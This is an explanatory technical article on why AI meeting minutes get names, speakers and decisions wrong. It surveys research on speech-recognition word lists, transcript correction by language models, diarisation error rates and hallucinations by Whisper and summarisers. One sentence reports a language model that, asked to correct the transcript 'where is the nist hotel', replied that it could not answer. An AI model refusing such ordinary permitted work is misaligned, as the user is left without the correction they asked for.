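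The obvious sources for such a list are the calendar invitation, the staff directory and the minutes of earlier meetings. An invitation lists the people expected to attend, but meetings are often about other people, such as customers, suppliers, job applicants or a colleague's replacement. A directory includes more people, but it also adds hundreds of irrelevant names that the recogniser could choose by mistake, and it usually omits outsiders and projects. Earlier minutes may contain project names, but not a name first introduced at today's meeting.

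A long list that omits the right words can be worse than no list. When Huber and Waibel gave the vocabulary method 250 distractors and none of the right words, its rare-word error rate on earnings calls rose from 18.73% to 28.98%. Most of the added errors were insertions of listed words that nobody had said. The attention method's rate rose less, to 21.99%, and the speech language models' rates did not change significantly.

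Minutes written by software are a poor source of names if they contain the recogniser's errors. If it wrongly wrote "Harvest" last week, last week's notes will supply "Harvest" again. In the synthetic meetings of Porada and colleagues, an OpenAI system recovered 68% of technical terms without its own output from earlier meetings and only 71% with it, while a Gemini system stayed at about 80%. Documents written by people should help more. In the simulated companies, a language model wrote the slides and emails from the same facts as the meetings, so their terms were correct. With these documents and voice samples of the speakers, the OpenAI system recovered 78% of terms and the Gemini system 84%.

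Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, tested a list compiled for everyday use. Nore, a volunteer transcriber, used a commercial tool on cassette interviews about Skagway, Alaska, from the 1970s and 1980s. For each recording, he entered the speakers' names, a short biography and 34 local terms, which the tool put into the prompt. The researchers retranscribed 19 cassette sides with and without this information.

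With OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the list made no detectable difference to the overall word error rate, but the listed terms made up less than 5% of the words. The error rate on complete listed phrases fell from 29% to 23%. The transcripts got "Skagway" right 194 times out of 227 with the list and 177 times without it. They got "Dyea", another local place name, right five times out of 11 with the list and never without it. These are modest gains for a short list made by someone who knew the material. The tapes were in poor condition, and even a good system typically had an error rate of 35% on them, so a list may do more for a clear online meeting. The result applies only to prompts, as the researchers did not test boosting or the Whisper methods.

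### Listed names that nobody said

A bonus for listed names makes the recogniser more likely to choose one of them when the sound is only a rough match. In one of the clips from Durmus and colleagues, a caller says "Good morning Johan". Without a list, a system from the company Argmax wrote "Yoran". With a list that included both Johan and Julien, it wrote "Julien".

The new error is harder to notice because Julien was on the call, whereas a reader may wonder who Yoran is. The list does make the recogniser more likely to get Johan's name right in general, so it can reduce the number of wrong names while making those that remain more convincing.

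In the cassette test by Cochran and colleagues, gpt-4o-transcribe produced 48 surplus uses of listed terms across all the tapes with the list and 18 without it. A use counted as surplus if it exceeded the number of times the term appears in the correct transcript. The increase was not consistent across cassette sides, and their preregistered test found no systematic effect. The count is also rough, because it compares totals and does not show whether a term is in the right place.

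Engineers can make a recogniser write fewer wrong names, but it then misses more of the names people say. Gu and colleagues tested their system on a list of 201 names, with and without part of the training that taught it to distinguish one list entry from another. With that part, 98.3% of the names it wrote were correct, compared with 90.8% without it, but the share of spoken names it found was 85.1% rather than 87.3%.

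Prompts can also damage the text around the names. When the prompt included the company name "Sify", the open-source version of Whisper spelled it correctly but then repeated it more than a dozen times in place of the rest of the sentence. OpenAI's transcription service, given three names from another clip, stopped after "Thanks a lot appreciate that" and left out the introduction of the next questioner. In a third clip, it switched to Swedish. Durmus and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures and do not say how common such failures are. They found that prompting raised the OpenAI service's overall word error rate, even though the service got more of the names right.

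### Names that do not sound the way they look

A recogniser can miss a name even when the list contains it. It has to match the sound with a vector it computed from the spelling, and this fails if the spelling suggests a different pronunciation. This is why Whisper wrote "Lodea" and "Latia" for "Lottia", although the word was on its list. The name "Eilidh" could easily cause the same problem.

Huber and Waibel collected 94 such words, each of which the vocabulary method had missed in at least two passages. They chose the words for being difficult, so the initial error rate of 82.8% describes only hard cases. In their remedy, when a user changes "Lodea" to "Lottia" once, the list gets an entry that matches the sound of "Lodea" but prints "Lottia". With one correction per word, taken from a different passage, the error rate fell to 30.6%. Finding and replacing the wrong spelling in the finished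 transcript lowered it only to 46.2%, because the recogniser often misspelled the word differently the next time. Using both methods lowered it to 24.5%.

The method needs a wrong word to correct, so it can't help if the recogniser skipped the name. It can also backfire when the wrong word is common. Correcting "Harvest" to "Tarvos" might suit a software company, but in a farm machinery firm's minutes it would also replace genuine uses of "harvest". Huber and Waibel tried to generate the corrections automatically and got no improvement, so somebody who knows the name has to spot the error at least once.

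Liu, Peng and Chng (2025) had more success with automation in *Zero-shot Context Biasing with Trie-based Decoding using Synthetic Multi-Pronunciation*. For each rare word that Whisper large-v3 got wrong, they used three voice generators to produce 18 recordings. Whisper transcribed these, and the researchers added its misspellings to the list as alternative forms of the word. During recognition, the software raised the score of each token that matched a listed form, then removed the increase if the rest of the form did not follow. On audiobooks with 1,000 distractors, the rare-word error rate fell from 9.86% to 5.66% on clearer recordings and from 17.55% to 9.90% on harder ones.

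Most of that gain came from boosting the correct spellings, which alone brought the rates down to 6.11% and 10.52%. In an earlier version without a filter, many of the extra forms were wrong, and the error rate for ordinary words on the clearer recordings rose from 1.94% to about 21%. To prevent this, the researchers kept a form only if it had at least three syllables and as many as the original word. By that rule, "Tarvos", with two syllables, would get no alternative forms. The voice generator also has to pronounce the name correctly, and if "Eilidh" (pronounced "AY-lee") was not in its training data, it may well get it wrong.

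### Letting a language model correct the transcript

Software can also leave the recogniser unchanged and ask a language model to correct its transcript. This works best when the rest of the sentence makes the error clear. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", where a model can use the context to correct "bread" to "breed".

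Names seldom come with such clues. Nothing in "Maybe Hayley could move the Harvest launch" looks wrong, for example. If a name looks odd, the model may replace it with a more familiar one. *Error-Aware TF-IDF Retrieval-Augmented Generation for ASR Error Correction* (2026) warns that language models are especially prone to hallucinate when correcting rare or unknown names.

A careless prompt can add far more errors than the recogniser made. Fang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V2, a model from 2024, to correct Mandarin transcripts and return only the corrected text. The character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts single characters, rose from 5.06% to 53.10%. Most of the new errors were insertions. In their English examples, models continued a sentence with invented text, repeated a word many times, corrected the speaker's grammar or returned nothing. Given the transcript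 "where is the nist hotel", a model replied that it could not answer the question.

Their remedy has three stages. First, the model checks whether the sentence contains an error and leaves it unchanged if it finds none. Second, the model finds the suspect word, works out its pronunciation, lists words that sound similar and chooses one that fits. It repeats these four steps until it reports more confidence in the new version than in the old one, or reaches a limit. Third, the model checks that it has completed every step and used the required format. If it has not, the software keeps the original sentence. The table shows the results as the researchers added each part.

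| Version | Character error rate | Nouns right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected transcript | 5.06% | 79.3% |
| Plain prompt | 53.10% | 55.1% |
| Check for errors first | 8.19% | 81.7% |
| Add the four steps | 7.05% | 72.3% |
| Add repetition | 4.89% | 77.7% |
| Add the final check | 4.69% | 81.1% |

Most of these safeguards thus served to undo harm the language model had caused. The complete method changed 1,568 sentences. It fully corrected 383 and introduced errors into 98 that had been correct, about one for every four it fixed. The other changed sentences apparently still contained errors, though often fewer than before.

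GPT-4o did better with the same method, reducing the character error rate on these recordings by 13 to 21% in relative terms. On English audiobooks the reduction was at most 11%. Newer models are probably less likely to ramble or refuse, but the final check still depends on the judgement of the model that made the correction. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, published in October 2026, still finds the same kind of damage and concludes that the overall word error rate does not reveal it.

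Correction aimed at names looks more promising. *RECOVER* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o corrects names using several alternative transcripts of the same speech. The system cut errors on names by up to 49% in relative terms, and on earnings calls it raised the share of correct phrases from 79% to 87% with almost no change in the overall word error rate. On very noisy recordings, however, merging the alternatives inserted extra words, which raised the word error rate from 35.8% to at least 40%. Having the model choose one of the alternatives avoided this.

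Even then, if every alternative contains "Hayley" and the company employs a Hayley, only the audio or a person who was there can show that the speaker meant Eilidh. The same limit applies to software that corrects the finished summary without using the recording.

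## Which transcript errors reach the summary?

A misheard word does no harm if the summary leaves it out, and summaries leave out most of what people say. The language model can also correct some errors from context. Errors in ordinary words therefore affect summaries fairly little. Names, numbers and the owners of tasks are more likely to be wrong in the summary, because the rest of the transcript seldom shows what they should have been.

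### Working out who said what

If several people share a microphone, or the platform mixes their voices, diarisation software has to tell them apart by sound. A common method cuts the speech into short pieces and computes a voiceprint for each, a list of numbers that is similar whenever the same person speaks. The software then groups similar voiceprints and counts each group as one speaker. Many newer systems use a neural network that predicts which speakers are talking at each moment, so they can mark two people as speaking at once.

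*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) describes three ways to combine diarisation with speech recognition. Software can run them separately and match words to speakers by timestamp, which goes wrong when the two sets of timestamps disagree. It can diarise first and then transcribe each speaker, which may cut off words at the edge of a turn. It can also use a single model to produce the words and speaker labels together.

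Miscounting the speakers does particular damage. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the CHiME contests, in which research teams transcribe conversations recorded with distant microphones. Most of the best systems first worked out who spoke when, then used that timeline to isolate each voice, and then transcribed it. An error in the count therefore affects every later step. It is also hard to build a system that counts speakers correctly in every kind of conversation. In one year's contest, a system did better than its rivals on four-person dinner parties but found too many speakers in two-person interviews, because its developers had tuned it too closely to the parties.

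People at meetings often talk at the same time. In NOTSOFAR-1, a research collection of short office meetings, about 30% of the speech overlaps with somebody else's. Vispute and colleagues tested several ways of handling overlaps in 20 of these meetings with their own system, ThyVoice. Its error rate, counting words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors, was 34% when it separated the voices first, about 43% when it transcribed the mixed voices, and 55% when it left the overlaps out. The transcripts from ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Deepgram assigned every word to a single speaker and did not mark overlaps, so later software had no way to identify the doubtful passages.

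A microphone across the room also picks up echoes and background noise. For *MISP-Meeting* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues recorded 163 real Mandarin meetings with both headsets and eight microphones on the table. Two versions of Whisper had character error rates 22 and 26 percentage points higher on the table recordings than on the headset recordings. The newer version's error rate on the table recordings was 61%. Combining the eight microphones to isolate each voice reduced it to 37%, and further training on similar meetings and adding video of the speakers' lips reduced it to 20%. The researchers supplied the true times of each person's turns, so these figures exclude diarisation errors.

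The ordinary word error rate (WER) ignores who spoke, so researchers use a stricter measure for meetings, the speaker-attributed error rate (tcpWER). To calculate it, an evaluator groups the automatic transcript's words by speaker label, then matches the labels to the real speakers in the way that gives the fewest errors.

The tcpWER uses the same formula as the WER, but a word counts as right only if it is attributed to the right speaker and falls close to the right time, within five seconds in the latest CHiME contest. A word attributed to the wrong speaker counts as two errors, a deletion for the person who said it and an insertion for the person who did not. If Eilidh says "I'll take that one" and the transcript attributes the line to a colleague, this adds no errors to the WER but eight to the tcpWER, two for each word.

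Vispute and colleagues ran current commercial services on 129 NOTSOFAR-1 meetings, using one distant microphone for each meeting. They measured cpWER, which is tcpWER without the time limit.

| Service | WER | cpWER | Average error in the number of speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 30.4% | 33.6% | 0.5 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 31.9% | 37.2% | 0.3 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 31.7% | 55.1% | 0.7 |
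| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize | not tested | 47.2% | 1.4 |

AssemblyAI and Deepgram got almost the same share of words wrong, but Deepgram attributed far more words to the wrong speaker. In meetings with three to seven speakers, OpenAI's service miscounted the speakers by 1.4 on average, and by 2.9 when the researchers added noise. ThyVoice's developers did not get the lowest cpWER, as their system scored 35.5%.

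When notes refer back to earlier meetings, each person must also keep the same label across meetings. Vispute and colleagues added a step that matched voiceprints across the 129 meetings. Only 12 people took part, but the step produced 14 to 16 identities from the ElevenLabs transcripts and 71 from the OpenAI transcripts. The researchers point out that putting a word under the wrong speaker can attach a commitment to the wrong person, while a missing word only loses information. They did not measure how often summaries misattribute commitments in this way, leaving that to future work.

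### Good summaries from bad transcripts

The best evidence that summaries can still be useful despite such high error rates comes from Cornell and colleagues, who had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise the contest systems' transcripts of the NOTSOFAR-1 meetings. The meetings lasted about six minutes and contained about 1,600 words. The prompt asked for about 200 words covering the key points, decisions and action items, with a clear indication of who said what. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the researchers generated eight summaries from each transcript.

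They scored the summaries mainly with G-Eval, in which a language model, here GPT-4o, compares each summary with the correct transcript. The model gives scores from 1 to 5 for consistency (whether the transcript supports every fact in the summary), relevance (whether the summary covers the important points) and coherence, and up to 3 for fluency.

The summaries got similar marks even though the tcpWER of the transcripts ranged from about 11% to about 70%. Most differences in marks between systems were within one standard error. A system that got only about half the words right and assigned them to the right speaker did roughly as well as one that did so for about 80%.

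Cornell and colleagues damaged the correct transcripts in three ways to find out how bad a transcript has to be before the marks drop. Deleting half the words at random gave a tcpWER of 49.8%. Assigning a random speaker to each utterance, with every word intact, gave 114%. Doing both gave 101%, less than reassigning speakers alone, because a deleted word counts as one error and a misattributed word as two. They report an appreciable drop in the marks only for the two versions with deleted words.

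Deleting half the words thus did more harm than the errors of some real systems with a higher tcpWER. One reason is that tcpWER also counts words assigned to the wrong speaker. A transcript with every word right but a quarter of them under the wrong speaker has a tcpWER of 50%, yet a summariser can still follow the discussion. Real recognisers also don't lose words at random. Many of their errors in conversation involve fillers, repetitions and false starts, which a summary would omit anyway.

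Summaries tended to get lower marks when the transcripts had more errors. Across 1,760 combinations of system and meeting, the correlation between tcpWER and consistency was −0.54, where −1 would mean that marks fall in exact proportion as errors rise. Squaring it gives 0.29, so differences in tcpWER account for about 29% of the variation in consistency. Some of this may be because difficult meetings are harder both to transcribe and to summarise. The correlation was −0.46 for relevance but only −0.22 for fluency, as Gemini wrote good English whatever the quality of the transcript.

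### What the quality scores miss

This test is too limited to show that transcript errors hardly matter for minutes. Before Gemini summarised a transcript, the researchers changed its speaker labels to match those in the correct transcript as closely as possible. They had to do this to compare the summaries fairly, but an office has no correct transcript to match against. The labels were also just "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", so the test did not cover the step where software may replace "speaker 2" with a name such as "Hayley".

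The shuffled transcripts also cast doubt on G-Eval's marks. Gemini had to indicate who said what, so random speaker labels should have filled its summaries with false attributions. If the marks did not drop much, they probably depended little on who had said or promised something. In early trials that did not instruct Gemini to name speakers, the summaries were so general that none of the scores correlated with transcript errors.

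The other scores were even less sensitive to transcript errors. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, so one wrong name in 200 words makes almost no difference. Gemini also wrote the reference summaries, using the correct transcripts. The simplest version of ROUGE had a correlation of −0.34 with tcpWER. UniEval, a smaller model trained to score summaries, had an overall correlation of −0.15.

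In one medical study, the apparent effect of transcript errors depended on how the summaries were scored. For *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues had nine language models summarise 20 simulated consultations between doctors and patients with African accents. Whisper got about 24% of the words wrong. On BERTScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to an expert's, GPT-4o scored 91.3 with correct transcripts and 90.9 with Whisper's. When another language model checked the summaries for key details, such as symptoms, diagnosis and treatment, seven of the nine models did worse with Whisper's transcripts. The average loss over all nine was about two points out of 100, and Llama 3.1 lost seven.

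Porada and colleagues used synthetic meetings in which the correct owner of every task is known, so they could check the names directly. An OpenAI system named the right owner for 49% of the tasks from the audio alone, and for 69% when it also had documents and voice samples from the simulated company. The faithfulness score that a language model gave the summaries rose only from 3.1 to 3.4 out of 5. In a smaller test, a Gemini system's faithfulness score fell slightly, although it got more names, numbers and owners right.

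Transcript errors may also do more damage to summaries of longer meetings. Chen and colleagues tested summaries of six meetings that averaged 31 minutes, comparing them with references that experts had edited. Summaries made from better transcripts were closer to the references. When the character error rate fell from 61% to 20%, one ROUGE score rose by 8.6% for brief summaries by Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 15% for detailed ones by Qwen 2.5 Max. Six meetings are too few for a firm estimate. The researchers also read the summaries and found that the same errors affected models differently. Gemini tended to leave out key points, whereas Llama 3.2 added content unrelated to the meeting.

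### Which words are worth repairing

If some errors matter more than others, repairing those should improve the summary more. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, tested this on 35 meeting transcripts from QMSum. They turned the transcripts into synthetic speech, added echo and increasingly loud office noise, and transcribed the result with a small version of Whisper. This gave seven versions of each transcript, including the correct one, with word error rates from 0 to about 0.9. Four language models then wrote summaries, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two summaries was better.

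The researchers found that summaries became significantly worse than those from correct transcripts once the WER reached a threshold between 0.07 and 0.3, depending on the model, and typically around 0.2. The commercial services in the NOTSOFAR-1 test had WERs above 0.3, so many recordings from a shared microphone would be past this threshold. GPT-4o-mini did best of the four models when there were few errors and worst when there were many.

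This threshold is much lower than the CHiME results would suggest, but the two tests differ. The tcpWER counts each misattributed word twice, so it is higher for the same transcript. Choosing the better of two summaries can reveal differences too small to change a score out of 5. The QMSum meetings are also longer, and most of the summaries answer a specific question, so the summarizer has less freedom to avoid a damaged passage.

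Next, Shapira and colleagues corrected only one type of word at a time, such as all the verbs, and had the models summarise again. Some types are much more common than others, so the researchers weighed the improvement against the amount of repair:

value of a repair = (gain in score / score with no errors) / √(fall in WER)

For example, a repair that improves the score by 5% and lowers the WER by 0.01 has a value of 0.05 / √0.01 = 0.5. A repair that improves the score by 20% and lowers the WER by 0.16 has the same value. The table shows averages over all noise levels. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs together.

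| Words repaired | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 0.499 | 0.537 | 1.346 | 0.193 |
| All content words | 0.479 | 0.322 | 0.581 | 0.357 |
| Nouns | 0.305 | 0.459 | 0.804 | 0.384 |
| Adjectives | 0.135 | 0.327 | 1.216 | 0.230 |
| Verbs | 0.073 | 0.229 | 0.702 | 0.145 |
| Adverbs | −0.023 | 0.223 | 0.956 | 0.017 |

Correcting names in the transcript improved summaries the most for three of the four models. For GPT-4o-mini, it helped almost seven times as much as correcting verbs. For Llama 3.1, however, correcting nouns helped twice as much as correcting names. When the same models answered questions about interviews and court cases, correcting names helped the most for all four.

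These values measure the benefit relative to the amount of repair, not the total benefit. Repairing every content word improved GPT-4o-mini's summaries more than repairing the names alone, but it meant correcting far more words. The experiment also confirms that transcripts with the same WER can differ greatly in usefulness. Repairing the content words in the worst transcripts lowered their WER from about 0.9 to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini summarized these repaired transcripts much better than unrepaired ones with the same WER.

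The results come from clear synthetic voices with added noise, an old, small recogniser, and language models chosen partly because they are cheap. Larger models may well repair more words on their own. But the judge compared overall quality, as in the CHiME test, and probably missed some wrong names. If so, repairing names matters more for meeting minutes than the table shows.

### What context can and cannot restore

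Both sets of results make sense if a summariser, like a model that corrects transcripts, can restore only words that are predictable from context. A meeting's main topics come up repeatedly, so if people say "launch" twenty times and the recogniser writes "lunch" for a few of them, the summary can still get the word right. A date or a task's owner may come up only once, and then nothing else in the transcript may show that "nineteenth" should be "ninth". Even with a correct transcript, the summariser can still mix up speakers.

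A more capable language model doesn't necessarily help. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, turned 1,500 written questions into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3. Four language models then answered each question from a short, correct text that contained the answer, so only the question could contain errors.

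The models differed in ability but lost similar shares of their accuracy. When Whisper got 7% of the characters wrong, they kept about 96% of their score on the original questions, and at 50%, they kept about two thirds. Stronger models gave better answers overall, but they recovered hardly any more of the information lost in transcription.

Even one wrong character could change the question. Korean has many short words that differ by a single syllable, which is written as one character. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the calendar of the "first dynasty". Jung and Choi found 1,206 cases with exactly one wrong character. One model answered 53% of these correctly, compared with 73% of all the original questions, although the two sets may not be equally difficult.

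Telling the models to expect errors did not help either. The researchers told them that the question came from speech recognition and might contain mistakes, and asked them to infer what the speaker meant. The two largest models' scores changed by less than one percentage point, and one smaller model got 3.5 points fewer answers exactly right. A meeting offers far more context than a short question, so models can probably correct more errors in a meeting transcript than they did in this experiment. The comparison is fairer for details that come up only once.

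In the synthetic meetings, outside information restored details that were lost when only the audio was used. For one task, the OpenAI system named the owner as "Bevan" when it had only the audio, and as "Devin" when it also had its own notes from earlier meetings. It wrote the correct name, Devon Ashby, only when it had the company's documents and voice samples. Over all the test meetings, this extra material lowered the WER only from 16.2% to 14.4%, but raised the share of correct numbers and dates from 68% to 88%. Porada and colleagues found that the documents accounted for nearly all the improvement in numbers, while both documents and voice samples helped with owners.

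Without speaker labels, a model has to work out from the conversation who is taking part. Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues tested this on French political debates in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness* (2026). To imitate the transcripts their company works with, they removed the speaker labels, capital letters and punctuation, and replaced some words with similar-sounding ones. They then examined the names of people in the summaries.

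A version of Mistral 7B, prompted to work step by step, left out 92% of the names it should have included and invented many of the names it wrote. It identified all the speakers in only 17% of the debates. A DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on debate summaries, left out 37% of the names, invented few, and identified all the speakers in 48% of the debates. On five of the company's own debates, though, it sometimes attributed quotations to politicians from its training examples, and a reader could not have detected these errors from the style of the summary. Both models are small, and larger ones would probably do better.

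### Summarising directly from the audio

A speech language model can write the summary directly from the recording, without a transcript. It then has access to the speakers' tone and, in principle, can compare the sound of a name with everything else in the meeting before writing it.

How much this helps should depend on what the transcript has lost. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) expresses the idea in terms of information:

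I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

Here A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. The formula describes tasks for which the audio adds almost no information about the answer once the transcript is available. On such tasks, according to the hypothesis, a speech language model should give the same answers, including the same mistakes, as a recogniser followed by the same language model. The speech language model could therefore do better only where the transcript is missing something, such as a reluctant tone or the right name.

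A direct model still has to recognise the name. In Huber and Waibel's tests, speech language models without a word list got more than half of the rare words in YouTube speech wrong. Such a model could write "Harvest" for "Tarvos" in the summary, just as a recogniser would in a transcript.

Jung and Choi compared the two approaches on their Korean questions. With clean recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes audio directly, answered 76% correctly, while Whisper followed by a similar Qwen language model answered 72% correctly. In the heaviest noise, accuracy fell to 56% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 46% for Whisper with the language model.

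Not all of this advantage comes from avoiding transcription errors. The language model in the chain got only 73% right even when it received the original written questions, so the direct model was better at the task. But the direct model's lead grew from about four percentage points to ten as the noise increased, which suggests that the audio still contained useful information that Whisper's transcript had lost. The experiment tested only one direct model, with questions of at most 100 characters.

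An hour of audio is much harder to process than a short question. Cornell and colleagues consider direct summarisation promising, but warn that audio takes up far more of a model's input than text, which requires more computation and makes it harder to keep track of a long meeting. Most systems therefore split long recordings into clips of under 30 seconds and process them separately.

Newer models have begun to remove this limit. *VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that takes 60 minutes of audio at once and transcribes the words with their speakers and times. It represents each second of sound in 7.5 steps, or 27,000 steps for an hour, which is not much more than the 20,000 or so tokens in an hour's transcript. But the model doesn't produce summaries, and Vispute and colleagues note that, according to its developers, it has no explicit way of handling overlapping speech.

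There is still little evidence on summarizing long meetings directly from audio. Chen and colleagues, whose recordings would suit such a test, left it to future work. *Beyond Transcripts* (2026) compared summaries of 13 recorded conversations by an audio version of GPT-4o with those by people and text models. The text models received cleaned transcripts, so the comparison tests what a voice adds to the words, not how well each approach handles misheard names.

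Direct summarisation also leaves no transcript to search, so a reader who doubts a line has to find the passage in the recording, if the organisation kept it.

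## Why do the models state things that nobody said?

Even when the recording is clear, the minutes may contain statements that nobody made. The speech recogniser can write words while the room is silent, and the language model, given a correct transcript, can report a decision from a discussion that ended without one. Both errors occur because the programs write one token at a time by picking a likely continuation, and they keep writing fluently when they have little evidence for what comes next.

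### How a recogniser writes over silence

A recogniser bases each token on the text it has already written and on the audio, X. If X is only the hum of a projector, it gives almost no reason to prefer one word to another, so

P(Y_t | Y_0, …, Y_{t−1}; X) ≈ P(Y_t | Y_0, …, Y_{t−1})

When a recording contains no speech, Whisper acts as an ordinary language model that ignores the audio. The correct output would be an empty transcript, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that Whisper has no token for silence. It can only stop writing, which it does badly. Once it has written one wrong word, that word helps determine the next.

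Newer recognisers can inherit the fault. Developers often train them on Whisper's transcripts, after filtering out the obviously bad ones and cutting the recordings down to the parts with speech, so the training data includes hardly any recordings whose correct transcript is empty. Cutting the recordings also makes the problem look smaller than it is. Zolkepli found failures in 0.41% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos cut this way, and in 54.70% of clips from an uncut YouTube collection.

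Zolkepli also ran Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. The large-v3 version, which users still download about 4.6 million times a month, wrote words for 61.9% of the clips of quiet room noise, 97.0% of those with music and 89.9% of those with other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the figure is 100% for all three. Published rates for the same model and audio can differ more than tenfold depending on whether an author counts only words or any output.

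Many of the invented passages are stock phrases, such as repeated acknowledgements, lines from subtitles and labels for applause. A summariser would probably leave out "Thank you for watching" because it would look odd in the middle of a budget meeting. An invented "okay" right after a proposal is more dangerous, because it could be mistaken for agreement. None of these studies checked whether the invented words ended up in a summary.

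Whisper can also get stuck repeating the same words. Zolkepli built clips in which a word or phrase occurs a known number of times. In the worst 5%, the faster "turbo" version transcribed at least 18 times as many repetitions as the clip contained.

### From *Careless Whisper* to newer recognisers

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known, though its rates are now out of date. The researchers ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, through Whisper. Aphasia is a language disorder that often makes people pause for a long time. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses.

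Koenecke et al. judged 38% of Whisper's inventions harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority. In one clip, the speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added several sentences about someone who "killed a number of people".

A rate of 1% matters for a long recording. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so if 1% of the windows contained an invention, an hour-long meeting would have about one. The only figure here for meeting audio is higher. Zolkepli found failures in 235 of 8,000 clips from the AMI meetings, or 2.94%, compared with 0.39% for earnings calls and 0.05% for parliamentary speeches. He counted a clip only if the output repeated a token at least six times in a row or contained words where a separate program detected no speech. This test would miss less obvious inventions,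 but it may also have counted some faint speech that the program failed to detect.

Later researchers turned to recordings without speech, where any text is wrong, because in ordinary speech it is hard to tell an invention from a misheard phrase. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues tested how the type and length of a sound affect the output, and listed the most common inventions so that software can delete them. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of their inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

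They have also found ways to reduce it. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) changed the model in a way that cut inventions on non-speech audio by over 80% without making speech recognition less accurate. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues lowered Whisper large-v3's rate of invention from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting its internal activity while it ran. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful inventions on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had used, though the model fell into loops on ten of them. Its developers removed the loops by deleting any word that lasted less than 50 milliseconds. But in the test by Harrington and colleagues, the same model seldom left a gap for unclear speech.

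Training a recogniser to write nothing when nobody speaks can also make it miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper, whose training data included recordings without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of the clips of room noise. But it recovered 41.1% of short phrases that somebody really said, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and it wrote nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech. In a meeting, a decision may consist of a short "yes" or "no, no". Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper both on clips without speech and on recordings in which a synthetic voice actually says the stock phrases. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings that contained no voices and had made a recogniser fail, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time.

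Replacing Whisper with a newer recogniser does not remove the problem either. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the noise recordings, and FunASR did for 29.3%. The researchers trained their own system to register how uncertain the sound is, and it wrote text for 4.5%.

Many products avoid the worst cases by running a speech detector first and sending only the parts with speech to the recogniser. This should work well for long silences, but it helps less with a cough or a burst of typing in the middle of somebody's turn.

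### From a correct transcript to a false line

Even when every word in the transcript is right and stands under the right speaker, the language model still has to turn talk into sentences that an outsider can follow. People say "this" or "the other one" and rely on their colleagues to know what they mean. Minutes have to name the thing, so the model supplies a name. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) collected over a thousand faulty answers that language models gave to questions about meetings. The most common fault, at 27%, was turning vague words into a definite claim.

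The model may also keep writing after it has run out of material from the transcript. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) examined summaries of chats between people and an AI assistant. Material that was not in the chat at all mostly appeared at the end of the summary, where the model often added a comment of its own.

Models also invent content by guessing from context. If somebody rejects a design, for example, the model may wrongly give cost as the reason because cost is a common one. Khairy and colleagues describe a model that reported concerns about cost when the speaker had talked about looks. Human minute-takers make such guesses too, but if they are in the room they can ask the speaker.

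Long meetings are harder to summarize because related remarks can be far apart. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the important content of a meeting is scattered over many turns, and that a remark may depend on something said much earlier. To write one line about a budget, the model may need a figure from the fifth minute and a condition from the fortieth, and it can pick up the wrong figure. If the software splits the transcript into pieces, the model may never receive both together.

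Hedges and negations are easy to lose because they are short and don't reveal what the discussion was about. A summary that keeps "launch" and "ninth of March" but drops "maybe" still looks like a good summary of the topic.

*What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that these features of conversation lead to errors. Annotators marked what made each of 35 meetings difficult and which errors appeared in the summaries. With GPT-3.5 and Zephyr, a small open model, hallucinations were associated with unclear references and complicated turn-taking, and more weakly with things that participants knew but did not mention. These are correlations from few meetings and old models.

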